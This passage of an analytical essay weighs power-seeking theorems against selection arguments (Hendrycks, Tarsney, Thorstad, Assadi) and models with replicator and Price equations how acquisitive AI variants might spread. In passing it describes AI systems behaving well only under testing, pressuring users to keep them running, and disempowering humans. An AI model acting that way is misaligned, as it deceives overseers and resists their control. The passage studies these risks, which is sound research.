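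Thorstad makes this point with an example about himself. He could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Only six of the 24 ways to rearrange those numbers make helping the best option. Adding more crimes to the list would shrink that fraction without making him more likely to commit one. He calls this the motivational inertness of involution, where an involution is a swap that undoes itself when repeated. How an agent would behave with rearranged values matters only if it could easily have ended up with them. His 2024 paper makes the similar point, under the heading of amorality, that the theorems leave out moral understanding and motivation, so a defender must argue that real systems will be badly deficient in them.

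### The count as a model of ignorance

Tarsney defends a version of the count in which the random draw represents only an observer's ignorance. If we know nothing about an agent's final goals, we have no reason to think it prefers one outcome to another, so we should treat every rearrangement of its utility function as equally likely. He also assumes that no range of utility functions has zero probability and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. A random agent has a utility function drawn from any distribution that meets these conditions, and it chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

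The agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events. At each position in the tree, it can still bring about a certain set of lotteries, which are assignments of probabilities to final outcomes. Tarsney asks when a ranking of positions predicts choices between them. The ranking is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1.

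Suppose one position offers every lottery that another offers, and at least one more. Tarsney proves that ranking positions by this kind of inclusion is strictly convergent, meaning that no agent does worse with the larger set and some possible agents do better. If the smaller set lies in the interior of the larger one, the ranking is absolutely convergent.

Interiority can be illustrated with an agent that values three outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0. In a weak position, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 50%, leaving 25% for each of the others. In a strong position, perhaps because it has more money or computing power, it can raise any one to 80%, leaving 10% for each of the others. Its best expected utility is 0.625 in the weak position and 0.85 in the strong one. An agent with different values would also prefer the strong position, unless it was indifferent between all three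 outcomes. The agent in this example would accept a risk of up to about 26% of getting the worst outcome if it would otherwise move from the weak position to the strong one.

Neither proof uses the assumption that rearrangements are equally likely, so both results avoid the most serious part of the measure objection. But they apply to few real choices, because most actions close off something that another action would have left open. Tarsney acknowledges this, and also that treating money or computing power as helpful for every goal is a considerable idealisation.

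Comparing positions that offer different things does require treating rearrangements evenly, and the results are weaker. Suppose an agent can accept a lottery with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three outcomes, or go on to choose between two others, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Going on offers more options, one of which is a rearranged copy of the first lottery. But an agent accepts the first lottery if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and goes on if it prefers the second to the first. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so the extra option doesn't make it more likely to go on. Tarsney recovers strict convergence only when a rearranged copy of one set lies in the interior of the other.

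No definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict choices in this way. Tarsney proves this using two positions that suit different kinds of agent. There are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, expects a value of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. So even if we can predict an agent's choice without knowing which outcomes it prefers, we need to know how demanding it is.

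According to Tarsney, this matters less if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would prefer that position to the alternatives, unless it already expects to do very well or would have to give up too much to gain power. He thinks the thesis may be fairly uninformative in a world of many rivals, like the one in selection arguments, where no agent can hope for that much power and seeking it is risky.

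Tarsney's reply therefore correctly describes what to expect from an agent we know nothing about. But we know something about trained systems, and he says he has not argued that their goals are anything close to random.

### Usefulness and pursuit

Tarsney quotes a different objection from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that some definitions of power make the thesis trivial. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without sacrifice, it is obviously useful. Tarsney replies that his own results are elementary but still informative, because they show that an agent may give something up or take a risk to gain power, as in the example above. Unlike the definition Gallow criticises, Tarsney's definitions also don't refer to the agent's particular ends.

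Gallow's own results are more limited. As Thorstad reports them, if we assume little about how designers build a system, we can expect it to favour keeping its options open, preserving its current aims and leaving less to chance. None of these tendencies obviously requires taking power from people. Gallow points out that disempowering humans could even remove some of the system's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

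The remaining challenge in Thorstad's 2024 paper, premise shifting, is that people use the theorems to support claims the theorems don't prove. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad separates the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity goes further still. An argument that agents generally tend to acquire resources doesn't need that stronger claim, but it does need to show more than that resources are useful.

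### What a selection argument has to show

For a selection argument, these objections become conditions on the growth calculation. Let $p_0$ be the share of AI systems that belong to acquisitive variants at the start, and let $f_t$ and $g_t$ be the factors by which acquisitive and other variants multiply in month $t$. If no new variants arrive, acquisitive ones make up the majority after $T$ months when

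$$\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\times\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{f_t}{g_t}>1$$

To pass the measure test, the argument must estimate $p_0$ from how often developers actually produce acquisitive variants, and it must do the same for any variants that arrive later. The estimate must also stay the same when someone redraws the categories. A share of running copies meets this condition, unlike a share of conceivable kinds, because dividing one kind of variant into ten changes the number of kinds but not the number of copies running.

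To pass the optimality test, the argument must be based on variants' actual growth rates, including the effects of their mistakes. It can't assume that acquisitive systems use their resources perfectly, or that selection will find the fittest possible variant. A difference in growth rate between existing variants is enough, but the argument's proponents must show that the difference comes from acquiring resources and that copies or successors inherit the tendency to acquire them.

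The counting test applies to the ratio $f_t/g_t$. Evidence for this ratio must come from the selection environment that AI systems actually face, not from the observation that resources would help in most environments one could describe. The size of the advantage matters as well as its direction. Variants that start at a 1% share and multiply by 1.2 a month, against 1.1 for the rest, become the majority in the 53rd month. If they multiply by 1.105 instead, they take more than 84 years.

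## The case that selection arguments avoid the objections

Hendrycks gives reasons to expect acquisitive AI systems to grow faster than others. His first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens people's control over that development. His second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

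### Competition between firms and militaries

The first premise starts with ordinary business decisions. Suppose an AI system has produced successful targeted adverts for a year from detailed instructions. Its owner may find it more efficient to ask for a new campaign and stop checking each step. Hendrycks expects companies to then give such systems access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire, and he expects companies that hold back to lose business to those that don't. In this story people give the systems resources, so no machine has to plan to take them.

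Armed forces face a harsher version of the same choice. Hendrycks imagines leaders who think that giving AI systems more autonomy carries a 10% risk of losing control of them, but that refusing while their opponents go ahead means certain defeat in a war. Some would accept that risk, although none wants to lose control.

His historical evidence is that developers have already given up transparency for performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Neural networks have since replaced such programs in most uses, although even their developers don't fully understand them. This shows that competition can weaken a safety property. It is much weaker evidence that the market favours acquisitive systems, since a system can be hard to understand without being acquisitive.

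*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies training, rather than market competition, as the main selection pressure on AI systems at present. Training adjusts a network towards whatever its developers reward. The paper suggests that selection by developers and users, who replace systems based on how they perform after release, could become more relevant in future.

### From selection to selfishness

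Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it tends to spread its own information, such as its code or habits, often at the expense of others. The system doesn't have to intend this. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would become less common. By this definition, an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone unemployed has often behaved selfishly.

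He gives several reasons why selfish systems would spread. A system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will do better whenever an undetected offence would help. Owners are less likely to switch off a system that runs much of their daily business than one they can do without. A system with more money and influence can do its owner's work better, which encourages people to adopt it, and it might also pressure its users into keeping it. Testing may not remove these traits, because a system could behave well only during tests, just as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions for official inspections.

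Hendrycks doubts that the mechanisms by which animals evolve to help one another would protect people from AI systems. Reciprocity works only while both sides have something to offer, which is why people rarely cooperate with ravens. A tendency to favour relatives would make AI systems favour each other over people. Cooperative groups can outcompete selfish ones, but once people had nothing to add, a group of AI systems would do better without them.

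Even if all this is right, a selfish system need not be acquisitive. Hendrycks concedes in an appendix that hoarding resources can reduce fitness, because a system may spread further by spending them on successors. He notes that elephants evolve to be smaller and less powerful where there are no predators. He also argues that an AI system obsessed with making paperclips would not be very fit among rivals without that obsession. Selection therefore favours acquiring resources only to the extent that they lead to more copies.

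People still choose which systems to build and buy, but Hendrycks thinks this changes little, because competitive pressure mostly leads them to pick whatever keeps them from falling behind. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, instead compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders can select for docility.

### Outcomes that nobody chose

Competition between actors can take the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* and gives farming as a historical example. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, and Assadi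 thinks most people would probably not have chosen the change.

In this case, selection favoured a practice that was good at capturing and holding a resource. We can explain why farmers ended up with most of the land without knowing what fraction of possible human goals farming serves, or assuming that early farmers made the best possible decisions. But this is only one example, and we can't infer from it how fast an acquisitive AI system would spread.

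Assadi also describes how competition might make digital minds that can easily copy themselves more focused on their work, or more afraid of underperforming. They might gradually lose any goals that don't help them compete, just as the ancestors of whales lost their feet. In another of his hypothetical scenarios, civilisation spreads through space without coordination, and agents that use resources only to reproduce and claim more space gradually displace agents that want the resources for anything else. The researcher Allan Dafoe coined the term "value erosion" for the risk that competition permanently and drastically reduces what humanity might achieve.

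Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government ($G$), strong coordination between states or other actors ($C$), and a technological advantage for defenders so large that groups can safely ignore their rivals ($D$). If competition prevails whenever all three are missing, then

$$P(\text{evolutionary future})\ge P(\text{no }G)\times P(\text{no }C\mid\text{no }G)\times P(\text{no }D\mid\text{no }G,\text{no }C)$$

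Someone who puts each factor at 50% must accept a probability of at least 12.5%. Assadi would lower the figure to allow for the chance that human extinction or an AI takeover comes first. He doesn't defend any particular estimate, but argues that anyone who dismisses the possibility needs to be very confident about at least one of the three conditions.

He also reports a counterargument from the researcher Carl Shulman. Groups that care about something other than winning could compete as hard as anyone else until they were safe from rivals, then pursue their own values. They would still gather resources in the meantime, so competition could favour acquisitive behaviour even if Shulman is right that it need not erode values.

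### The replicator model

A replicator model follows how the shares of different types change when some multiply faster than others. In the simplest version there are two types. Suppose that acquisitive systems grow at rate $a$ and all other systems at rate $b$, so that after time $t$ their numbers have multiplied by $e^{at}$ and $e^{bt}$. Let $s=a-b$ be the growth advantage of the acquisitive type, and $p_t$ its share of the population. Dividing one number by the other gives

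$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{st}$$

The left-hand side is the odds that a system picked at random from the population is acquisitive. This is the monthly calculation from earlier in continuous form, where factors of 1.2 and 1.1 correspond to an $s$ of about 0.087 per month. The acquisitive type reaches half the population when the odds equal 1, which happens at time

$$T=\frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

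| Starting share | Periods to reach half, $s=0.1$ | Periods to reach half, $s=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 22 | 220 |
| 1 in 100 | 46 | 460 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92 | 921 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 138 | 1,382 |

In the replicator model, cutting the starting share of acquisitive variants from one in a hundred to one in a million, a factor of 10,000, only triples the time they need to take over the population. Showing that these variants are far rarer than expected therefore delays the predicted outcome but doesn't change it. In a counting argument, by contrast, the share is the predicted probability. If one in a million reward functions led to resource acquisition and training picked one at random, the chance of getting an acquisitive system would be one in a million.

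The growth advantage matters much more. If $s$ is ten times smaller, the wait is ten times longer. The equation does not assume that acquisitive systems win, because if $s$ is negative, it describes their decline. At $s=-0.1$, the acquisitive type falls from half the population to 1% in 46 periods.

The number of years depends on the length of a period. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), an evolutionary model of AI systems, a generation is one cycle of improving a model or agent. If $s$ is 0.1 per cycle, 46 cycles take less than a year when each cycle lasts a week, and 46 years when each lasts a year.

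### The three tests

Few authors discuss both selection arguments and the power-seeking theorems. Thorstad's survey of the leading defences of instrumental convergence covers the theorems and an informal argument from misalignment, but not selection. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* rejects instrumental convergence but accepts that unsupervised Darwinian competition could produce ruthless AI systems. It doesn't discuss the theorems. Neither work tests selection arguments against the objections to the theorems, so the comparison here is a reconstruction from both literatures.

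The replicator model handles the measure objection well because its starting share $p_0$ is a proportion of running systems, not a weighting over possible goals. A rough estimate of $p_0$ is enough to predict the outcome, since a tenfold error changes when it occurs by only about 23 periods when $s$ is 0.1. But the estimate has to come from outside the model, and it depends on any variation bias, a tendency of the development process to produce some kinds of variant more often than others.

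The model doesn't need an optimal agent either, because growth rates already include the effects of mistakes. An acquisitive system that wastes most of what it gathers will still spread if the remainder lets it grow faster than its rivals. The system doesn't even need a goal, as Spiegelman's RNA molecules show. So Turner's warning that a trained system may not have reward as its goal doesn't affect the calculation, which depends on how fast systems spread, not on why they behave as they do.

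The counting objection was that an actual system is not a random draw from the space of possible systems. In the replicator model, "most" refers to systems that exist. If 65% of running agents are acquisitive, an agent picked at random from them has a 65% chance of being acquisitive. Thorstad's complaint that adding imaginary crimes to a list doesn't make him more likely to commit one therefore doesn't apply here. The same reasoning wouldn't justify a 65% forecast for a new model that a developer is training in a different way.

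Selection arguments also avoid Thorstad's objection that the theorems ignore designers, because $s$ depends partly on what developers and buyers choose to build, copy and withdraw. Careful designers could therefore make $s$ negative.

### What the model assumes

The model assumes that the acquisitive variant exists. It also ignores chance, which matters when there are few copies. Suppose the number of successors each copy leaves follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.1. A line that begins with a single copy has only about an 18% chance of avoiding extinction. With 20 independent copies, the chance that at least one line survives is about 98%. A variant with a one-in-a-million share is therefore much more likely to survive in a population of a billion, where it has 1,000 copies, than in a population of a million, where it has one.

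Copying also has to be faithful. Copying a file preserves everything in it, but developers often retrain the systems they copy. Suppose that acquisitive systems lose the trait at rate $u$ per period and become ordinary ones. If $u$ is smaller than $s$, the acquisitive share settles at

$$p^*=1-\frac{u}{s}$$

With $s$ at 0.1 and $u$ at 0.03, the acquisitive type's share settles at 70%. If $u$ is 0.1 or more, the type dies out despite its growth advantage. Assadi points out that operators may be able to reset AI systems to an earlier state if their goals drift. This would be one way to raise $u$, but only if the operators noticed the drift and the earlier version lacked the trait.

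The assumption of a constant advantage is harder to defend. If $s$ changes, the outcome depends on its total over time. A variant that starts at 1% and has an advantage of 0.1 for 20 periods reaches about 7%. If a change in the market then turns the advantage into an equal disadvantage, the variant is back at 1% after another 20 periods. Assadi argues similarly that when technology changes quickly, institutional practices that suit one level of technology don't have time to take over before the next level arrives. He thinks selection could become strong again if technological change eventually slows. On that view, the rapid progress that makes AI generations short may also prevent any one trait from staying advantageous for long.

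Rare but heavy losses also matter. In the framework that *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) extends, selection favours inherited behaviours that maximise compounded growth over the long run. Suppose an acquisitive variant alternates between good periods, when it multiplies by 1.5, and periods when regulators crack down, when it multiplies by 0.6. Every two periods it shrinks to 90% of its previous size, even though its average factor is 1.05. A cautious rival whose numbers never change would eventually overtake it. An estimate of $s$ based on a run of good periods would therefore have the wrong sign.

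The model also has only two types. If a developer releases a non-acquisitive system that grows even faster, perhaps because it is cheaper to run, the same mathematics predicts that it will displace the acquisitive one.

### Cowen's request for a model

Hendrycks makes his case almost entirely in words. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen noted that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models and asked why Hendrycks didn't build one before reaching such extreme conclusions. By Cowen's account, Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%.

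Cowen wanted any such model to include two features. The first is that people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they did when they chose GPT-4 over GPT-3.5. AI systems would therefore evolve to please people, at least for a while. He accepted that some people might want ruthless systems, but doubted that most people try to hire ruthless employees.

The second feature is contracts. Economists study how a principal, such as an employer, can set an agent's rewards so that the agent acts in the principal's interest. If AI systems are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average payoff, Cowen thought people might be able to get the best possible result from them. If AI systems are risk-averse, they will shirk somewhat but in many cases still do a fair amount of work. If they don't work at all, people may stop investing in them, and selection will act against them.

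The replicator equation doesn't give Cowen what he asked for, because it takes $s$ as an input and he wanted to know what determines $s$. His first feature suggests splitting $s$ into two parts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that extra resources add 0.15 per period to an acquisitive variant's growth rate, while the loss of users who dislike its behaviour subtracts 0.10. Then $s$ is 0.05, and a variant that starts at 1% reaches half the population in about 92 periods. If the loss of users subtracts 0.20 instead, $s$ is −0.05 and the variant declines. Hendrycks and Cowen disagree about which case is more realistic, and the equation can't be used to decide between them.

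Later models have begun to include more of what Cowen asked for. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models AI systems that design their own successors. It acknowledges that people will decide, at least initially, which systems get computing resources and therefore which lineages grow. But its AI systems don't communicate with one another and can't change how they design their successors in response to what people do, so contracts are hardly possible in the model.

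*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* models human and AI populations that affect each other's growth. Its AI systems don't reason about human welfare or choose to cooperate, so any behaviour that benefits people has to spread through selection. The paper argues that mutual benefit alone doesn't explain why selection would favour such behaviour, and identifies conditions under which selection favours no alignment at all.

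## Whether the supply of variants replaces the measure over reward functions

The replicator model describes selection among existing variants, which other processes must produce. Developers train new models, users rewrite prompts and some AI systems edit the code of their successors, and each of these processes produces some kinds of system more often than others. A critic can therefore raise the measure objection again, because a selection argument needs a distribution of variation, which is how often each kind of variant arises. If its proponents merely guess at that distribution, they have replaced the theorems' unsupported weighting over reward functions with an unsupported weighting over variants.

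In the replicator calculation, making the acquisitive variants' starting share 10,000 times smaller only tripled the time they needed to take over. That calculation assumed that acquisitive variants existed from the beginning, that every copy resembled its original and that there was only one other type. Without those assumptions, the distribution of variation can determine which variant takes over as well as how long it takes.

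### Selection and biased transmission

The average member of a population can change because some members leave more copies than others, or because copies differ systematically from their originals. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, separates these two causes. Let $z$ be the amount of some trait that a system has, $w$ the number of copies or successors it leaves, and $\Delta z$ the average difference between its successors' trait and its own. Then

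$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z=\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)+\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Bars and E both stand for averages over the population, so $\Delta\bar z$ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The covariance, Cov, measures selection and is positive when systems with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. The other term measures biased transmission, the average change between a system and its successors. This average is weighted by the number of successors, so a system that leaves few contributes little to it (*Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, 2011).

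The weighting can change the result. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) describes a population in which traits change only in sick individuals that don't reproduce. An unweighted average of the changes would be far from zero, but the weighted average is zero because every individual that reproduces passes on its trait unchanged. Similarly, if developers retrain only the systems that nobody copies, they don't change the next generation.

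According to *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018), the equation requires only an ancestor population, a descendant population, the trait value of each member and a record of which ancestor each descendant came from. Because it assumes so little, it can't predict anything until someone supplies the growth rates and the changes in transmission.

### Developers who retrain what they copy

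In the replicator model, an acquisitive type whose copies sometimes lose the trait can settle at a fixed share, and the reason is easier to see with the Price equation. Suppose that expansionist AI systems, which try to obtain more computing power and wider access, multiply by 1.10 per generation, while restrained systems multiply by 1.00. Developers retrain a fraction $u$ of the expansionist copies, which turns them into restrained ones. (These figures are invented.) Let $z$ be 1 for an expansionist system and 0 for a restrained one, so that the average of $z$ is the expansionist share $p$. The terms of the Price equation are then

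$$\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)=0.1\,p(1-p),\qquad \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)=-1.1\,u\,p$$

Here is what happens when $u$ is 5%.

| Expansionist share | Selection term | Transmission term | Change in share per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.0090 | −0.0055 | +0.3 percentage points |
| 45% | +0.0248 | −0.0248 | none |
| 80% | +0.0160 | −0.0440 | −2.6 percentage points |

Selection is weak when nearly all systems are of the same type, because there is little difference for it to act on. Retraining removes more expansionists the more of them there are. The two effects balance at

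$$p^*=1-11u$$

which is 45% when $u$ is 5%. If $u$ exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1%, expansionist systems die out, since 1.10 multiplied by 10/11 is exactly 1.00.

Retraining can also accidentally make restrained copies expansionist. Suppose developers convert 10% of expansionist copies, which alone would eliminate them, but also make 1% of restrained copies expansionist. The expansionist share then settles at about 23%. Without any growth advantage, the share depends entirely on this variation bias, and converting 5% of expansionist copies and 1% of restrained ones would still keep it at about 17%.

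The critic is therefore right that selection arguments need a fact about variation that can't be derived from growth rates. But $u$ is how often developers do something to actual copies, so people who disagree about its value can check it by counting.

The equation also can't be applied repeatedly using only the average trait, because each step requires the trait's whole distribution (*A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution*, 2013). The example avoids this problem because it has only two types, so the share of one determines the whole distribution. If expansionism came in degrees, its average level today wouldn't be enough to predict its average level several generations from now.

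### When new variants are rare

The retraining example starts with both types. But a forecast about AI also has to cover kinds of system that nobody has built yet, and variation bias affects those differently.

For much of the twentieth century, evolutionary biologists held that selection, not bias in mutation, determines the direction of evolution. They reasoned that mutation can't overcome opposing selection because mutation rates are tiny compared with selection coefficients, which measure the growth advantage of one variant over another. In *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution* (2001), Yampolsky and Stoltzfus showed that this reasoning assumes the relevant variants are already present, so that mutation only adds a few more of each and makes little difference. When a population has to wait for a new variant, a bias in which ones arise can strongly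 influence the result even if mutation rates are small.

Stoltzfus (2018), in *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause*, compares evolution to a blind robot climbing a mountain. The robot reaches for a nearby hold and tends to move to it if the hold is higher. If the limbs on its left side are longer, it will try more holds on the left and so climb up and to the left, although it has no preference for going left.

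The mathematics is simple when new variants are very rare. If a variant starts as a single copy and its advantage $s$ is small, its chance of surviving and spreading is about $2s$. The rate at which variants of a given kind take over is therefore proportional to the rate $\mu$ at which they arise, multiplied by $s$. For two kinds, $i$ and $j$, the odds that the next takeover is by $i$ are

$$\frac{P_i}{P_j}=\frac{\mu_i}{\mu_j}\times\frac{s_i}{s_j}$$

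Suppose that an acquisitive variant would multiply 10% faster than existing AI systems, and that a variant that is merely pleasant to use would multiply 5% faster but arises ten times as often. The odds that the pleasant variant takes over next, rather than the acquisitive one, are about five to one (10 × ½). This treats a variant's chance of survival as proportional to its growth advantage, which is reasonably accurate here. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, as in the earlier extinction example, the survival chances are about 9.4% for the pleasant variant and 17.6% for the acquisitive one, which gives odds of 5.3 to one.

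So a tenfold error in the distribution of variation now changes the odds of which variant comes next by a factor of ten, rather than just causing a delay of 23 periods. A tenfold error in the relative advantage would have the same effect on the odds. This is the strongest argument that the measure objection returns.

Stoltzfus tested the formula in simulations in which one variant had a 2% advantage and the other had a 1% advantage but a mutation rate up to 1,000 times higher. In populations of 100 and 1,000, the results closely matched the formula. In populations of up to a million, the match was less exact, but the mutation bias still influenced the outcome. He then repeated the simulation with both variants already present, each making up 0.5% of the population. The bias now had almost no effect, and the fitter variant nearly always won.

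He illustrates the difference with two restaurants. At a buffet with five apple pies and one cherry pie, a customer who prefers cherry takes cherry, and the numbers matter only if there is no cherry pie. At a sushi conveyor, the customer accepts or refuses each dish as it passes. If five salmon dishes go by for every tuna dish, a customer who prefers tuna may still eat mostly salmon. Whether variation bias matters for AI depends largely on whether the supply of AI variants is more like the buffet or the conveyor.

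### How large the bias can be

A tenfold difference in how often variants arise is small compared with the differences in some biological systems. In *The arrival of the frequent*, Schaper and Louis (2014) studied RNA molecules, which are chains that are built from four chemical letters and fold into shapes. They treated the sequence of letters, which is inherited and can mutate, as the genotype, and the folded shape, which selection acts on, as the phenotype. For chains of 20 letters, there are about 1.1 trillion sequences but only 11,219 shapes, and a small minority of those shapes accounts for most of the sequences.

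They first asked how long a population takes to discover a new shape. Let $N$ be the population size, $L$ the length of the chain, $\mu$ the mutation rate per letter and $\phi$ the probability that a mutation produces the shape in question. In a diverse population, the median waiting time is approximately

$$T=\frac{\ln 2}{N L\mu\,\phi}$$

A shape that mutations produce a tenth as often as another therefore takes ten times as long to appear. In less diverse populations, the other factors in the formula change, but the waiting time is still inversely proportional to $\phi$.

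Simulations with 20-letter chains supported this. The most common shapes appeared after about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, more than 42% of the shapes that a single mutation could have produced still hadn't appeared. Schaper and Louis estimated that finding all of them would take over 10 trillion generations, so waiting times would span ten orders of magnitude.

Schaper and Louis then tested a common shape against a fitter but rarer one. All 1,000 molecules in the population, each 12 letters long, started with the same shape, which was less fit than either of these. A mutation had a 6.7% chance of producing the common shape and a 0.15% chance of producing the rare one, a ratio of about 45 to 1. The common shape had a 0.2% advantage over the starting shape, and they repeated the simulation with different, larger advantages for the rare one. The common shape was much more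 likely to take over first, even when the rare shape was much fitter. No single mutation led directly from the common shape to the rare one, so a population that had adopted the common shape couldn't easily switch to the rare one. The review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) also calls this effect the "ascent of the abundant".

These are simulations of short molecules, but there is related evidence from nature. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* compares how often each shape occurs in living things with two predictions, one made by folding random sequences and the other by drawing shapes at random. Folding random sequences predicts the natural frequencies very well, even though it ignores selection, while drawing shapes at random gives very different frequencies.

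This comparison bears on the measure objection because the modeller of RNA doesn't get to choose what to count. "Equally likely" means different things for sequences and for shapes, just as it depended on what one counted with the charging docks in the robot's shutdown room. But mutations change the letters of a sequence, so anyone who wants to know which shapes will arise has to count sequences. The same should be true of AI systems, where many different prompts or sets of weights lead to the same behaviour. What matters is how often each behaviour results when people and machines write prompts and train networks, not its share of a list of possible behaviours.

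The RNA results can't show whether resource acquisition is a common or a rare result of AI development. Variation often favours simplicity, which may be a clue. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports strong evidence of this bias for RNA shapes, a model of protein assembly and a model of the genes that control cell division in yeast. Turner's simplicity prior is a similar assumption about reward functions. But a tendency to acquire resources might be simple or complicated to produce in a neural network, and the yeast model gives no reason to prefer either answer.

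### Large populations, strong selection and long times

A defender of selection arguments can reply that these effects occur only under unusual conditions. The evolutionary biologist Erik Svensson suggested in 2022 that mutation bias would be effective only if populations were small, selection was weak, mutation rates were high or certain other conditions held. Cano, Couce and colleagues answered in *Misrepresenting biases in arrival* that the theory requires none of these conditions. In their view, Svensson was treating mutation and selection as opposing forces, whereas selection "discerns only among realized options".

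Population size matters only in combination with the rate at which variants arise. Their product is the mutation supply, the number of relevant new variants per generation. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* (Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues, 2023) describes simulations that measured the influence of mutation bias on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (fully proportional). The influence was close to 1 when the supply was about one variant in 10,000 generations. It fell to 0 as the supply increased, with most of the fall between one variant in 100 generations and one in every generation.

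AI development probably includes both extremes. To use invented numbers, suppose that people write ten million prompts a month and that one in a million makes an agent acquisitive. About ten acquisitive prompts then appear every month, so selection soon has some to act on. Now suppose that companies complete 24 large training runs a year and that one in 1,000 produces an acquisitive model. The expected wait is about 42 years, and more common variants will have many chances to spread first. The reply based on large populations is therefore more convincing for traits that a prompt or a little fine-tuning can produce than for traits that require a new frontier model.

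Stronger selection does little to help a variant that arises less often than its rival. Stoltzfus varied the larger of the two variants' advantages from 0.1% to 20% while keeping their ratio fixed, and the odds of each outcome hardly changed. Doubling both advantages doubles both chances of survival, which leaves the odds the same. An acquisitive variant that arises a tenth as often as its rival therefore needs about ten times the rival's advantage to compensate, however strong selection is overall.

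Very strong selection can even reduce the importance of differences in fitness, because no variant's chance of survival can exceed 100%. Cano and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Maclean and colleagues, who exposed 284 bacterial cultures to the antibiotic rifampicin. Mutation rates varied 30-fold among the resistant mutants for which they were measured, but the mutants' advantages were so large that their estimated chances of survival varied only from 45% to 83%. How often each mutant evolved was roughly proportional to its mutation rate, and the fittest mutant was not the most common. Likewise, if several AI variants would each spread rapidly, which one does so first may depend mostly on how often each arises.

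The reply is stronger over long periods. Suppose the pleasant variant in the example takes over. The acquisitive variant would still multiply about 5% faster, so it would have a chance to take over each time it arose. Cano and colleagues confirm that if there is a single best combination of traits, and the benefit of each trait doesn't depend on the others, variation bias affects how a population reaches that combination and how long it takes, but not whether it gets there. In Stoltzfus's analogy, the robot spirals up a smooth dome but reaches the same summit.

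Selection can get stuck on a variant that is fitter than similar variants but not the fittest overall. This could happen with AI if the first successful variant changes which later variants have an advantage. For example, customers who have built their business around a restrained system might refuse to give its successors more access, so that an acquisitive variant no longer has an advantage when it appears. A long period of selection also doesn't help if the environment keeps changing. If a variant has a median waiting time of 50 generations and the market changes every ten, the variant has only about a 13% chance of arising before the next change, and after the change it may no longer be the fittest.

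AI systems can also adapt faster by looking for improvements themselves. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* proves, in its model, that natural selection alone can take arbitrarily long to adapt a population if the best type is initially rare. If agents can learn and pass on what they learn, this dependence on rarity disappears, and agents that generate and test several variants of themselves adapt faster still. But they adapt towards whatever the tests reward, so if the tests reward the wrong behaviour, more searching leads agents to it sooner. To predict which variants such agents will produce, one would need to know how they evaluate their own changes, and the number of conceivable variants would matter much less.

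### An experiment on the evolution of prompts

Biologists usually distinguish variation bias from selection by letting variants arise while preventing selection from acting on them. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) did this with AI agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each population contained 20 agents, all running Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that the model receives with each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent attempted the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

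Each agent started with 1,000 units of an imaginary currency and earned 100 per answer, whether right or wrong. Under the accuracy rule, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. Under the token rule, it instead paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the experimenters replaced it. They chose a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation".

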